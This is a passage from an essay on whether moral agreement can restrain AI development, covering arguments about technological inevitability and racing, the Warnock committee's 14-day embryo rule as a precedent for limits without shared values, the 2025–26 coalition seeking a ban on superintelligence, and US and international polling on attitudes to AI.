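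Inertia, unlike ideological momentum, does not depend on belief. A commuter in Houston drives to work without holding any particular belief about cars. AI already has some of this inertia. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and the owner of a half-empty data center needs customers, whatever the owner believes about humanity's future.

Hughes thought that values had some power over technology. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991), he compared electricity supply in early twentieth-century Chicago and London. Chicago had a single cheap system. London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might make toast, light an office and read at home on different kinds of electricity. British engineers were as good as American ones, but Parliament had protected the right of parishes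 and other local authorities to control the supply within their own boundaries, some of which dated from the Middle Ages.

A political value thus shaped a major technology for decades. Londoners still got electricity, but they paid higher prices for it, and in 1926 Parliament approved a national grid. On the scale of constraint, local control was a level 3 rule about how suppliers worked, and it lasted until the cost became embarrassing. Hughes also thought that a system is easier to shape while it is young. If AI follows that pattern, cultural groundwork that takes 30 years may come too late to change much.

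Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a harsher account, which he first set out in 2015 as "military-economic adaptationism" and explained to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Scholars who reject determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

In Dafoe's account, most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength. Its neighbors then have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group, and eventually nearly every surviving group uses it, even if nobody judged that it makes life better. Dafoe mentions farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. It spread anyway, and did not need an ideology to promote it.

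Dafoe's argument is a bigger problem for moral consensus than Sutton's, because it holds even if nearly everyone agrees. A hundred countries could sincerely renounce a weapon and still have to reconsider when one neighbor builds it. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which describes conditions under which firms race toward AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and says only money and physics constrain them. That is slightly too strong, since New York had already passed its AI safety law, but the law does not limit how capable a model may be.

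The mechanism is weaker where someone has authority over all the competitors. Factory owners who hired children undercut those who refused, until legislatures banned the practice for everyone. So Dafoe's argument gives little reason to doubt that Congress could restrain competition among American companies, but strong reason to expect trouble between the United States and China. The mechanism can also be slow. Farming took thousands of years to displace foraging, and a country that fell a year behind in AI would not disappear. How much the delay would harm that country depends on how large an advantage AI provides.

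Critics complain that when experts tell citizens what is coming, citizens stop imagining alternatives and so lose their choice. Dafoe replies that campaigners waste their effort wherever the system will fully counteract it. He works for one of the competitors, which is a reason for some suspicion, but he published the argument years before he took the job, so he did not invent it to excuse himself.

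### Is the future of AI already written?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base a general theory of history on competition. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. They compare humanity to a stream that people can dam for a while but cannot stop from reaching the valley floor.

The essay points out that inventors often independently make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminum on different continents, without knowing of each other. Isolated societies also develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, much as in Spain. The essay concludes that societies discover technologies in roughly the order determined by nature and economics.

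Barnett and colleagues think the fair comparison for AI is nuclear weapons, rather than nuclear power or human cloning, which seem to show that restraint can work. They argue that nuclear power had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, whereas nothing else could do the job of nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread. AI offers an even broader advantage, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

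Simultaneous discovery shows that inventions tend to arrive once their prerequisites exist, but not that people must then use them. It also shows little about what a society with other aims would invent, since Hall and Héroult were both trying to sell cheap aluminum to industrial economies. The Aztecs are better evidence of convergence, but they had no steel. Their defeat fits Dafoe's account better, although smallpox and Cortés's local allies were also major causes.

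The treatment of counterexamples could easily become circular. Countries have held back some technologies for decades, and defenders of the argument can always say afterward that those technologies were not useful enough. To avoid this, defenders have to define beforehand what counts as a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI may well meet that standard, but this is a forecast, and past cases such as aluminum cannot confirm it.

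Despite its title, the essay also concedes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and denies only that they can forgo it. Many campaigners want a delay, and a binding limit on how fast companies develop AI would be level 4, the highest on the scale. Mechanize itself assumes that the timing can change, since the essay ends by inviting engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". A legislature could presumably delay automation if a few engineers can speed it up.

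The Cosmos Institute calls the doctrine "technocalvinism", a faith that excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects instead that humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and that a civilization that acted deliberately could choose among technologies. This also answers Sutton's first premise. However, it shows only that this is possible, and coordination would have to improve before superintelligence arrives.

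### The moral case for speed

Many people who want AI sooner think that delay is wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, along with material abundance and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Andreessen went further in 2023 and said that if people die because someone blocked the AI that could have saved them, their deaths are a form of murder. Campaigners for restraint therefore face a rival moral claim as well as greed or indifference.

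About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million more deaths, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. If the reduction were smaller, hurrying would save more of the people alive today. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should therefore want to hurry, but many of the researchers in the 2023 survey should not, provided that a delay would make AI safer.

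Some critics also object that refusing AI is a luxury for countries that already have doctors, teachers and electricity. The World Health Organization expects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. A mother who lives a day's walk from a clinic may reasonably prefer a chatbot's advice to none, and resent a campaigner in London who finds it dehumanizing. Governments have made a similar argument. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

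This is a strong argument against keeping existing tools from poor countries, but a weaker one against slowing the development of new models, because the mother could still use today's chatbot during a pause. Full automation might even hurt countries whose main advantage is cheap labor. Barnett and colleagues promise abundance but do not explain how a garment worker in Bangladesh would get a share of it after a robot replaces her.

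### What belief adds to incentive

The origins of AI companies suggest that their builders' beliefs, and not just competition, help explain the pace of AI. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, the latter as a non-profit. AGI had no customers then, so the founders had to believe in it before there was a market for it. Researchers who thought OpenAI was moving too fast later left to found Anthropic. Their worry about danger seems to have been sincere, and it led them to create a competitor to OpenAI.

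Beliefs also determine how much a country expects to gain from winning the race. Under President Joe Biden, several US officials came to think that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, and they restricted chip exports to keep China from being first. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would bring such dominance. If it would not, racing may be in nobody's interest, and the incentive to race came largely from the officials' own mistaken forecasts.

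Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the race for decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce a race, Chinese leaders have reason to fear falling behind and to speed up. The Americans can then cite this as proof that they were right. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, also calls the idea of a race a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

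A Transformer article, which draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives evidence that companies promoted the idea of a race before they had much proof of one. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI plan concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want AGI, raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

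There is less evidence that the prophecy of a race is self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is relevant evidence, but it is only one remark. China's emphasis on practical uses may also owe more to a shortage of advanced chips than to a calmer view of AI. If so, more chips would bring its companies into the race regardless of what American officials say.

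The change of US administration offers a rough test of how much beliefs about AGI affect policy. Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and his administration has favored selling American technology abroad over denying it to China. Chip policy changed along with beliefs about AGI, but neither administration tried to slow American developers, and both thought the United States had to stay ahead of China.

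Succession also doesn't require anyone to want it. In *Alignment and succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that researchers could bring it about by pursuing their own goal of building powerful AI, without acting on any grand principle. Even if China abandoned AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers.

But both companies are American, and a single federal law could bind them both. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill, so the warning may not have decided the outcome. Still, belief can matter even if incentives explain nearly everything, because a legislature can remove the incentive for domestic companies to race, but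 its members are much less likely to do so if they believe the country will then lose to China.

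## The case for agreeing on limits without agreeing on values

A federal law to restrain American AI companies would probably need votes from socialists, evangelicals and China hawks, who won't soon agree on what a human being is. People who hold the third view think these groups don't have to. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about the work on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s. When someone marveled that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, they replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

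### Rawls and Sunstein

The American philosopher John Rawls called his version of this idea an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he assumed that citizens of a free country will always disagree about God, morality and the good life. They can still accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Baptist may support religious freedom because he believes God wants people to choose faith freely, while an atheist may support it because she thinks the state should not judge beliefs.

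Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other, but only because neither side could win, and whichever became stronger would have gone back to persecution. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gains power keeps the shared principle because it thinks the principle is right.

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Three neighbors might vote to protect a rare owl, one because he believes God made it, another because it eats mice, and the third because she likes owls. None of them needs a theory of nature to do this, and they may get along better if they don't discuss one.

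Rawls's citizens agree on general principles, and each has a moral reason for them. Sunstein's neighbors need only agree about the owl, and their reasons can include self-interest. This makes agreement easier to reach, but Rawls would expect it to be less stable, since a neighbor who values the owl for catching mice may change his mind if he gets a cat. Sunstein also described the opposite pattern, in which people agree on an abstract word such as "equality" but disagree about what it requires. Much of the agreement in Barry Bozeman's survey of public values is of this kind.

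Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute between researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable systems. They thought the two groups could set their theoretical disagreement aside if it seemed too hard to resolve and they shared an urgent practical problem. One of their examples is rules against AI-generated disinformation, which one person might support to protect the next election and another out of fear that a poorly informed society will handle advanced AI badly.

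They also named three dangers. Because the parties never work out where their agreement stops, it may break without warning when AI changes. A quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better one. And the parties may settle on a principle, such as "responsible" AI, that is too vague to guide action. Stix and Maas considered this the worst outcome, since the groups would have given up their argument without getting a policy. In 2023 the philosophers Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher addressed the same dispute and advised both groups to separate the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk.

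### How 14 days became the law

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Scientists could now keep human embryos alive outside the body, and no British statute regulated the use of those embryos. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of the new techniques, and what policies and safeguards they needed.

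The committee's 16 members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo. Some thought it had the status of a person from fertilization, so research on it meant killing one human being to benefit others. Others thought that a cluster of cells without nerves was not yet a person, and that using it could spare families infertility and inherited disease. No experiment could settle the disagreement. In its 1984 report, the committee called the question of when personhood begins a mixture of fact and moral judgment and went straight to how people ought to treat embryos, a method Sunstein named a decade later.

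The committee still needed a limit, and its witnesses proposed several. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, and the British Medical Association preferred 14 days. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, pointed to the primitive streak, a thickening that appears at about day 15 and marks the axis of the future body. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so one can argue that it is not yet a single individual.

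The committee chose a limit of 14 days, which the biology made defensible but did not require. Someone who cares only about pain would set the limit much later, and someone who thinks life is sacred from fertilization would set it at zero. A fixed number of days was also easier for courts to apply than a stage of development, because embryos grow at different speeds. Even so, three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others objected to creating embryos for research.

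Parliament nearly banned embryo research altogether. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped it, and opponents defeated the bill only by using up the time available. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned on what the research could do for families, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made it a crime to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act takes to happen by the end of day 14 at the latest. This is level 4 on the scale of constraint.

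The rule also spread abroad. In 2016 the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues counted at least 12 countries with the rule in law, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research had adopted it in its guidelines. The United States had no federal law imposing it on privately funded laboratories. But when teams in Cambridge and New York first kept human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days in 2016, both ended their experiments before the limit. The New York team was following a norm that funders, journals and universities could enforce without a statute.

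Before those experiments the rule had barely constrained scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Once they could, pressure to relax the rule grew. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion of the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator backed the same limit a year later. Supporters of the change want to study why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks, a period for which researchers have very little tissue.

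The committee never agreed on why research should stop at day 14, which matters now because there is no shared reason to consult when deciding whether day 28 is acceptable. A Catholic who opposed the rule in 1984 may defend it today as better than the alternative, while a scientist who welcomed it may now want to drop it. But most of the argument is about where to put the limit, and few scientists propose having none. The rule has held in British law for more than three decades without agreement on the philosophy behind it.

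After the 1985 vote, scientists had good reason to accept a limit, because Parliament might otherwise have banned their work altogether. AI campaigners lack that advantage, since AI companies face no such threat and a ban on superintelligence would cost them money from the first day. The companies do want Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single federal one. Congress could offer that in exchange for a limit, but the companies would surely rather agree to audits instead.

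### The AI coalition of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which had asked in 2023 for a six-month pause, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of an early institute newsletter, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The total is about 134,000 in the institute's later list of open letters.

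In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought church leaders, unionists, conservatives and progressives together in New Orleans. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, which sets out 33 principles under five headings. The institute wrote the preamble itself, according to its *Keep The Future Human* (2026). By November more than 900 people and 313 organizations had signed the declaration.

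The Pro-Human Assembly followed in Washington on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people heard Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, speak one after the other, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

The camps want noticeably different things. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the clash between the two men's policies and named Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, as another participant. Union leaders shared the platform with Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally of 6 January 2021, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected the signatories' reasons for signing the Statement.

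| Camp | Who signed or took part | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Scientific grounds for thinking superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it |
| Nationalist right | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Amy Kremer | In Bannon's case, to cut China off from American AI, then regulate at home |
| Progressive left | Bernie Sanders | A treaty with China to pause advanced AI, and a ban on superintelligence |
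| Unions | Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers | In the AFL-CIO's case, collective bargaining and a say for workers in how AI develops |
| Religious leaders | Evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, papal adviser Paolo Benanti | In Moore's and Kim's case, tools that relieve suffering, and no machines beyond human control |
| National security | Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Jon Wolfsthal | In Wolfsthal's case, no release until developers know that AI cannot escape control |
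| Families and artists | Bereaved parents, Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Protection from harmful chatbots and, for Gordon-Levitt, AI that does not imitate people |

One organization convened all of this, which is a reason for caution. Signing takes little effort and does not show that Bannon and Bengio would work together if the organization stopped inviting them.

### Exact words and elastic ones

A legislator could easily turn parts of the declaration into a bill. Its signatories want companies to test chatbots' effect on suicidal thoughts before release, as drug makers test drugs. They want labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, an off-switch for powerful systems and no legal personhood for AI. They also want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

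Other principles do not specify a policy, so each camp can assume its own. The signatories agree that people should share broadly in AI's benefits, which a socialist may take to mean a tax and a libertarian may take to mean cheaper services. They oppose AI monopolies without saying whether to break up any company. The principles never mention China, chip exports, data centers or collective bargaining. Because of that last omission, the AFL-CIO's technology institute attached its own statement, in which it supports "the spirit" of the principles and adds eight policies for workers.

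The demand to prohibit superintelligence is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because its signatories support the same prohibition for reasons that range from extinction to immorality. But its terms are open to interpretation. Nobody has specified who would certify a scientific consensus, or how much public support counts as strong. Russell told Hardin that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the declaration, leads AI at Microsoft, where in November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". The declaration's wording allows him to say that his kind will be controllable.

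Warnock's committee had an easier task, because a laboratory can easily tell when an embryo is 14 days old. A developer might not discover that a system counts as superintelligence until after building it. An enforceable law would need to limit something inspectors can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training. The choice of limit would determine which companies have to stop, and some signatories might then find that they had agreed to different things.

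### When a bill names the losers

Sanders and Bannon reached that point on stage. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with President Xi Jinping. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories back to China. The two policies are not strictly incompatible. In 1972, the United States signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defenses while restricting what technology the Soviets could buy. But Sanders needs Beijing's cooperation soon, and Bannon's first step would make it harder to get.

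Smaller groups inside the coalition are divided too. *AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI by Gage, the head of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that building unions want the jobs from data center construction and resist a moratorium, while actors' and screenwriters' unions are fighting over consent and pay for training data. Some child-safety groups want websites to check users' ages, but civil liberties groups that also want companies held accountable see this as an identity checkpoint on the internet. Even "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, depending on the speaker.

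Opponents could use these differences to bargain with some members of the coalition and not others. Congress could offer strict rules on children's chatbots in exchange for overriding state laws on frontier AI. A parent who joined because of chatbots might reasonably take the deal, and a scientist who joined because of extinction risk would lose an ally. Gage (2026) describes a deeper division in *The AI factions*. The groups she calls AI populists object to who controls AI, while the AI safety camp fears the technology itself. Public ownership of OpenAI might satisfy a populist, but a publicly owned superintelligence could be just as dangerous.

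Members of such a coalition also risk criticism from their own side. The World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of allying with "the fascist right". Few voters read it, but a senator who hears the same complaint from his own donors may decide against another joint appearance.

### Several supports for one rule

Defenders of the third view can reply that a rule is harder to overturn when people support it for several independent reasons. If everyone opposes superintelligence because it might kill people, a convincing proof of safety ends the opposition. If some oppose it for that reason, others because it would concentrate power, and others because they think it impious, the same proof removes only part of the opposition.

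How much this helps depends on how many of the supporting groups the limit needs. For example, four groups might support a limit, each with a 30% chance of abandoning it within ten years, independently of the others. If any one group can protect the limit alone, it falls only if all four abandon it, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or just under 1%. If the limit needs all four, it falls when any one of them abandons it, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

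American politics contains both situations. A new law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so losing one group can defeat it. Blocking a change takes far fewer people, and the coalition's clearest success was in blocking one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had opposed it alongside Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley. The margin exaggerates their strength, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted with them once it was clear the moratorium would fail. They also did not have to agree on any rule for AI, only that states should remain free to make some. The dispute continued that December, when Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

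The calculation also assumes that the groups change their minds independently, but fear of China could sway several at once. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium days before the Assembly because "we will lose the race to China". That argument might persuade a union member, a general and a nationalist, even if they joined the coalition for different reasons. It is much less likely to persuade a parent who wants companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal teenagers, because a country can require those tests without falling behind. If so, the coalition's most secure gains will probably be level 3 rules on products that people already use, and the hardest limit to win will be the one on superintelligence, which the coalition first formed around.

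## How much moral agreement about AI exists

If most people already think AI is wrong, campaigners don't need to build coalitions among people with different values. Surveys can test whether most people think so, but the result depends heavily on the question. About 80% of Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if that means AI develops more slowly, while about 27% agree that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

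### From concern to prohibition

The Pew Charitable Trusts pay for most of the work of Pew Research Center (2026), including *Americans and AI 2026*. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. The polls in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) come from the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, respectively, which both campaign for stricter rules. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of Americans for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, funded by the John Templeton Foundation, the Morgridge Institute and the university's research foundation.

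| What respondents chose or agreed with | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% | Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Vigers and Lall, 2025, US adults |
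| Mandatory safety and security standards rather than no regulation | 78% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters |
| Develop superhuman AI never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 64% | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults |
| Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | The same poll |
| Creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | Eom and colleagues, October 2025, 2,519 adults |

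Concern is the weakest of these answers because it does not commit anyone to a policy. A patient can be more concerned than excited about surgery and still consent to it. Fewer people expressed this concern about AI than said it is advancing too quickly, partly because Pew also let them say they were equally concerned and excited, which 37% did.

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, but 52% said it does equal amounts of both. An October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post left almost no room for a middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

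Support for rules depends on the alternative offered. Gallup's alternative was to develop AI "as quickly as possible" with fewer rules, and the AI Policy Institute's was no regulation at all. Few people want either. In the Gallup survey, 80% favored rules and 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have given both answers (80 + 79 − 100 = 59).

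Pollsters have seldom asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) came close. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, but the pollsters didn't tell them that being careful might mean falling behind. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely.

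The 64% of respondents who resisted superhuman AI, roughly what others call superintelligence, include 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable and 30% who said "never". The first group objects to the danger, and its condition is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence asks for. Many in the second group may also be thinking of danger but doubt that anyone could prove safety. Respondents had just read a description of superhuman AI, with a sentence on its promised benefits and its "extreme risks", so some answers were probably first impressions.

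### Whether the objection is moral

Few national surveys ask directly whether creating AI is wrong. In the Wisconsin survey, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and 24% took neither side. Only 24% agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong. Yet 59% thought that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", and 64% thought it would make it too difficult to say what is human. Many people seem to feel that AI threatens something important without concluding that nobody should build it.

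Other respondents see a moral case for AI. Eom and colleagues report that 26.7% agreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, almost exactly the same share as called creating it wrong. They also report that 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits. These questions covered all AI, and the description that respondents read mentioned film recommendations and medical research. More respondents might well express moral opposition if asked about superintelligence alone.

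Psychologists call it moralization when people come to see a preference or practical matter as a question of right and wrong. One sign is that good results don't change a person's mind.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, looked for this sign in representative samples of Americans. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the application, and most of these opponents said they would oppose it whatever the consequences. If "most" means more than half, moral opponents could be from about 3% to 44% of the public, depending on the application. In an earlier version of the preprint, moral opponents were the majority of those who opposed AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

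The same people usually justified their opposition in practical terms. Ordinary polls could therefore understate moral opposition, since someone who cites a worry about jobs may also think AI is wrong. The finding itself could overstate it. As Inzlicht points out, the finding rests on self-reports, and people can be mistaken about what would change their minds, as many early opponents of in vitro fertilization were.

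The preprint's last study therefore looked at behavior. The researchers recontacted earlier participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help. People whose moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that the attitude lasts and affects what people do, although moralizers may differ from others in other ways that also lead them to avoid AI.

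For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from 2,357 Americans. The public accepted automation in 30% of occupations with AI as it was, and in 58% when asked to imagine AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human. About 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant.

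A March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) shows a milder form of resistance to AI in medicine. Even if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% of respondents would want both to read theirs, 14% would want only a human, and 3% would rely on AI alone. Most respondents would therefore accept the use of AI but object to it replacing the doctor.

For most jobs, then, resistance weakens as AI improves, while a minority of people object on principle, especially when the work consists of one person caring for another. These studies covered uses of AI, so they don't show whether people who reject an AI priest would also want to stop a company from training a more capable model, which is the question that matters for a limit on frontier AI.

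### Can messages create moral conviction?

There is little experimental evidence on whether campaigners could enlarge the minority who think AI is morally wrong. In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. We can infer little about opinion a year later from the effects of reading a few headlines, and people can worry about a catastrophe without thinking that AI is wrong.

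*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for longer and found that their moral judgments shifted after they discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot, and remained shifted 14 days later. When people adopt a moral view to match others around them, the change usually fades within about three days. The experiment did not test messages about AI risk, so it does not show whether they would have a similar effect. The result may also worry AI's opponents, since AI companies run the most popular chatbots.

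Nobody seems to have compared a message about human dignity, such as Pope Leo's, with a message about danger and followed up with the same people a year later. For now, the claim that essays and sermons can produce moral agreement about AI depends on historical evidence rather than experiments.

### Parties, faiths, generations and countries

Democrats and Republicans differ less about AI than about most political issues. In the October Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in a non-random sample of 5,154 people want strict regulation.

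Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Trump's return to the White House probably explains this better than developments in AI do. The shift suggests that many people take their view of AI partly from their party, whereas firm moral convictions should depend less on which party holds power.

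Republicans may also be growing less worried about the pace of AI. In a late spring 2026 poll for The Economist, 66% of them said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll in the fall, only about half said so, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Trump's attacks on AI fears may have had some effect, but the polls' different samples and wording could also explain the drop. AP and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, presumably funded the fall poll, as they did an earlier one in the series (AP-NORC Center, 2026).

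Figures for religious groups are scarce. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of Catholic voters had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Pope Leo had not yet published his encyclical, but the Church's long-standing teaching on human dignity had evidently not made Catholics more hostile to AI than other Americans.

According to Gallup, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. It's unclear whether they want AI development to slow down. AP-NORC found more concern about its speed among people under 30 than among those over 60, but Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (January 2026) found less among voters under 30 than among those 65 and over.

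Americans are also unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about three-quarters of respondents in India and two-thirds in China were willing to trust AI, compared with about four in ten Americans.

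Such online surveys overrepresent educated city dwellers in China and India, and Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The surveys also measure views on AI's benefits and trust in AI, so they can't show how many people think building it is wrong. But they show no sign of a moral consensus against AI in either country.

### People who use what they distrust

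About half of American adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. The share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Among Pew's respondents, 49% used chatbots and 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 12% must be in both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

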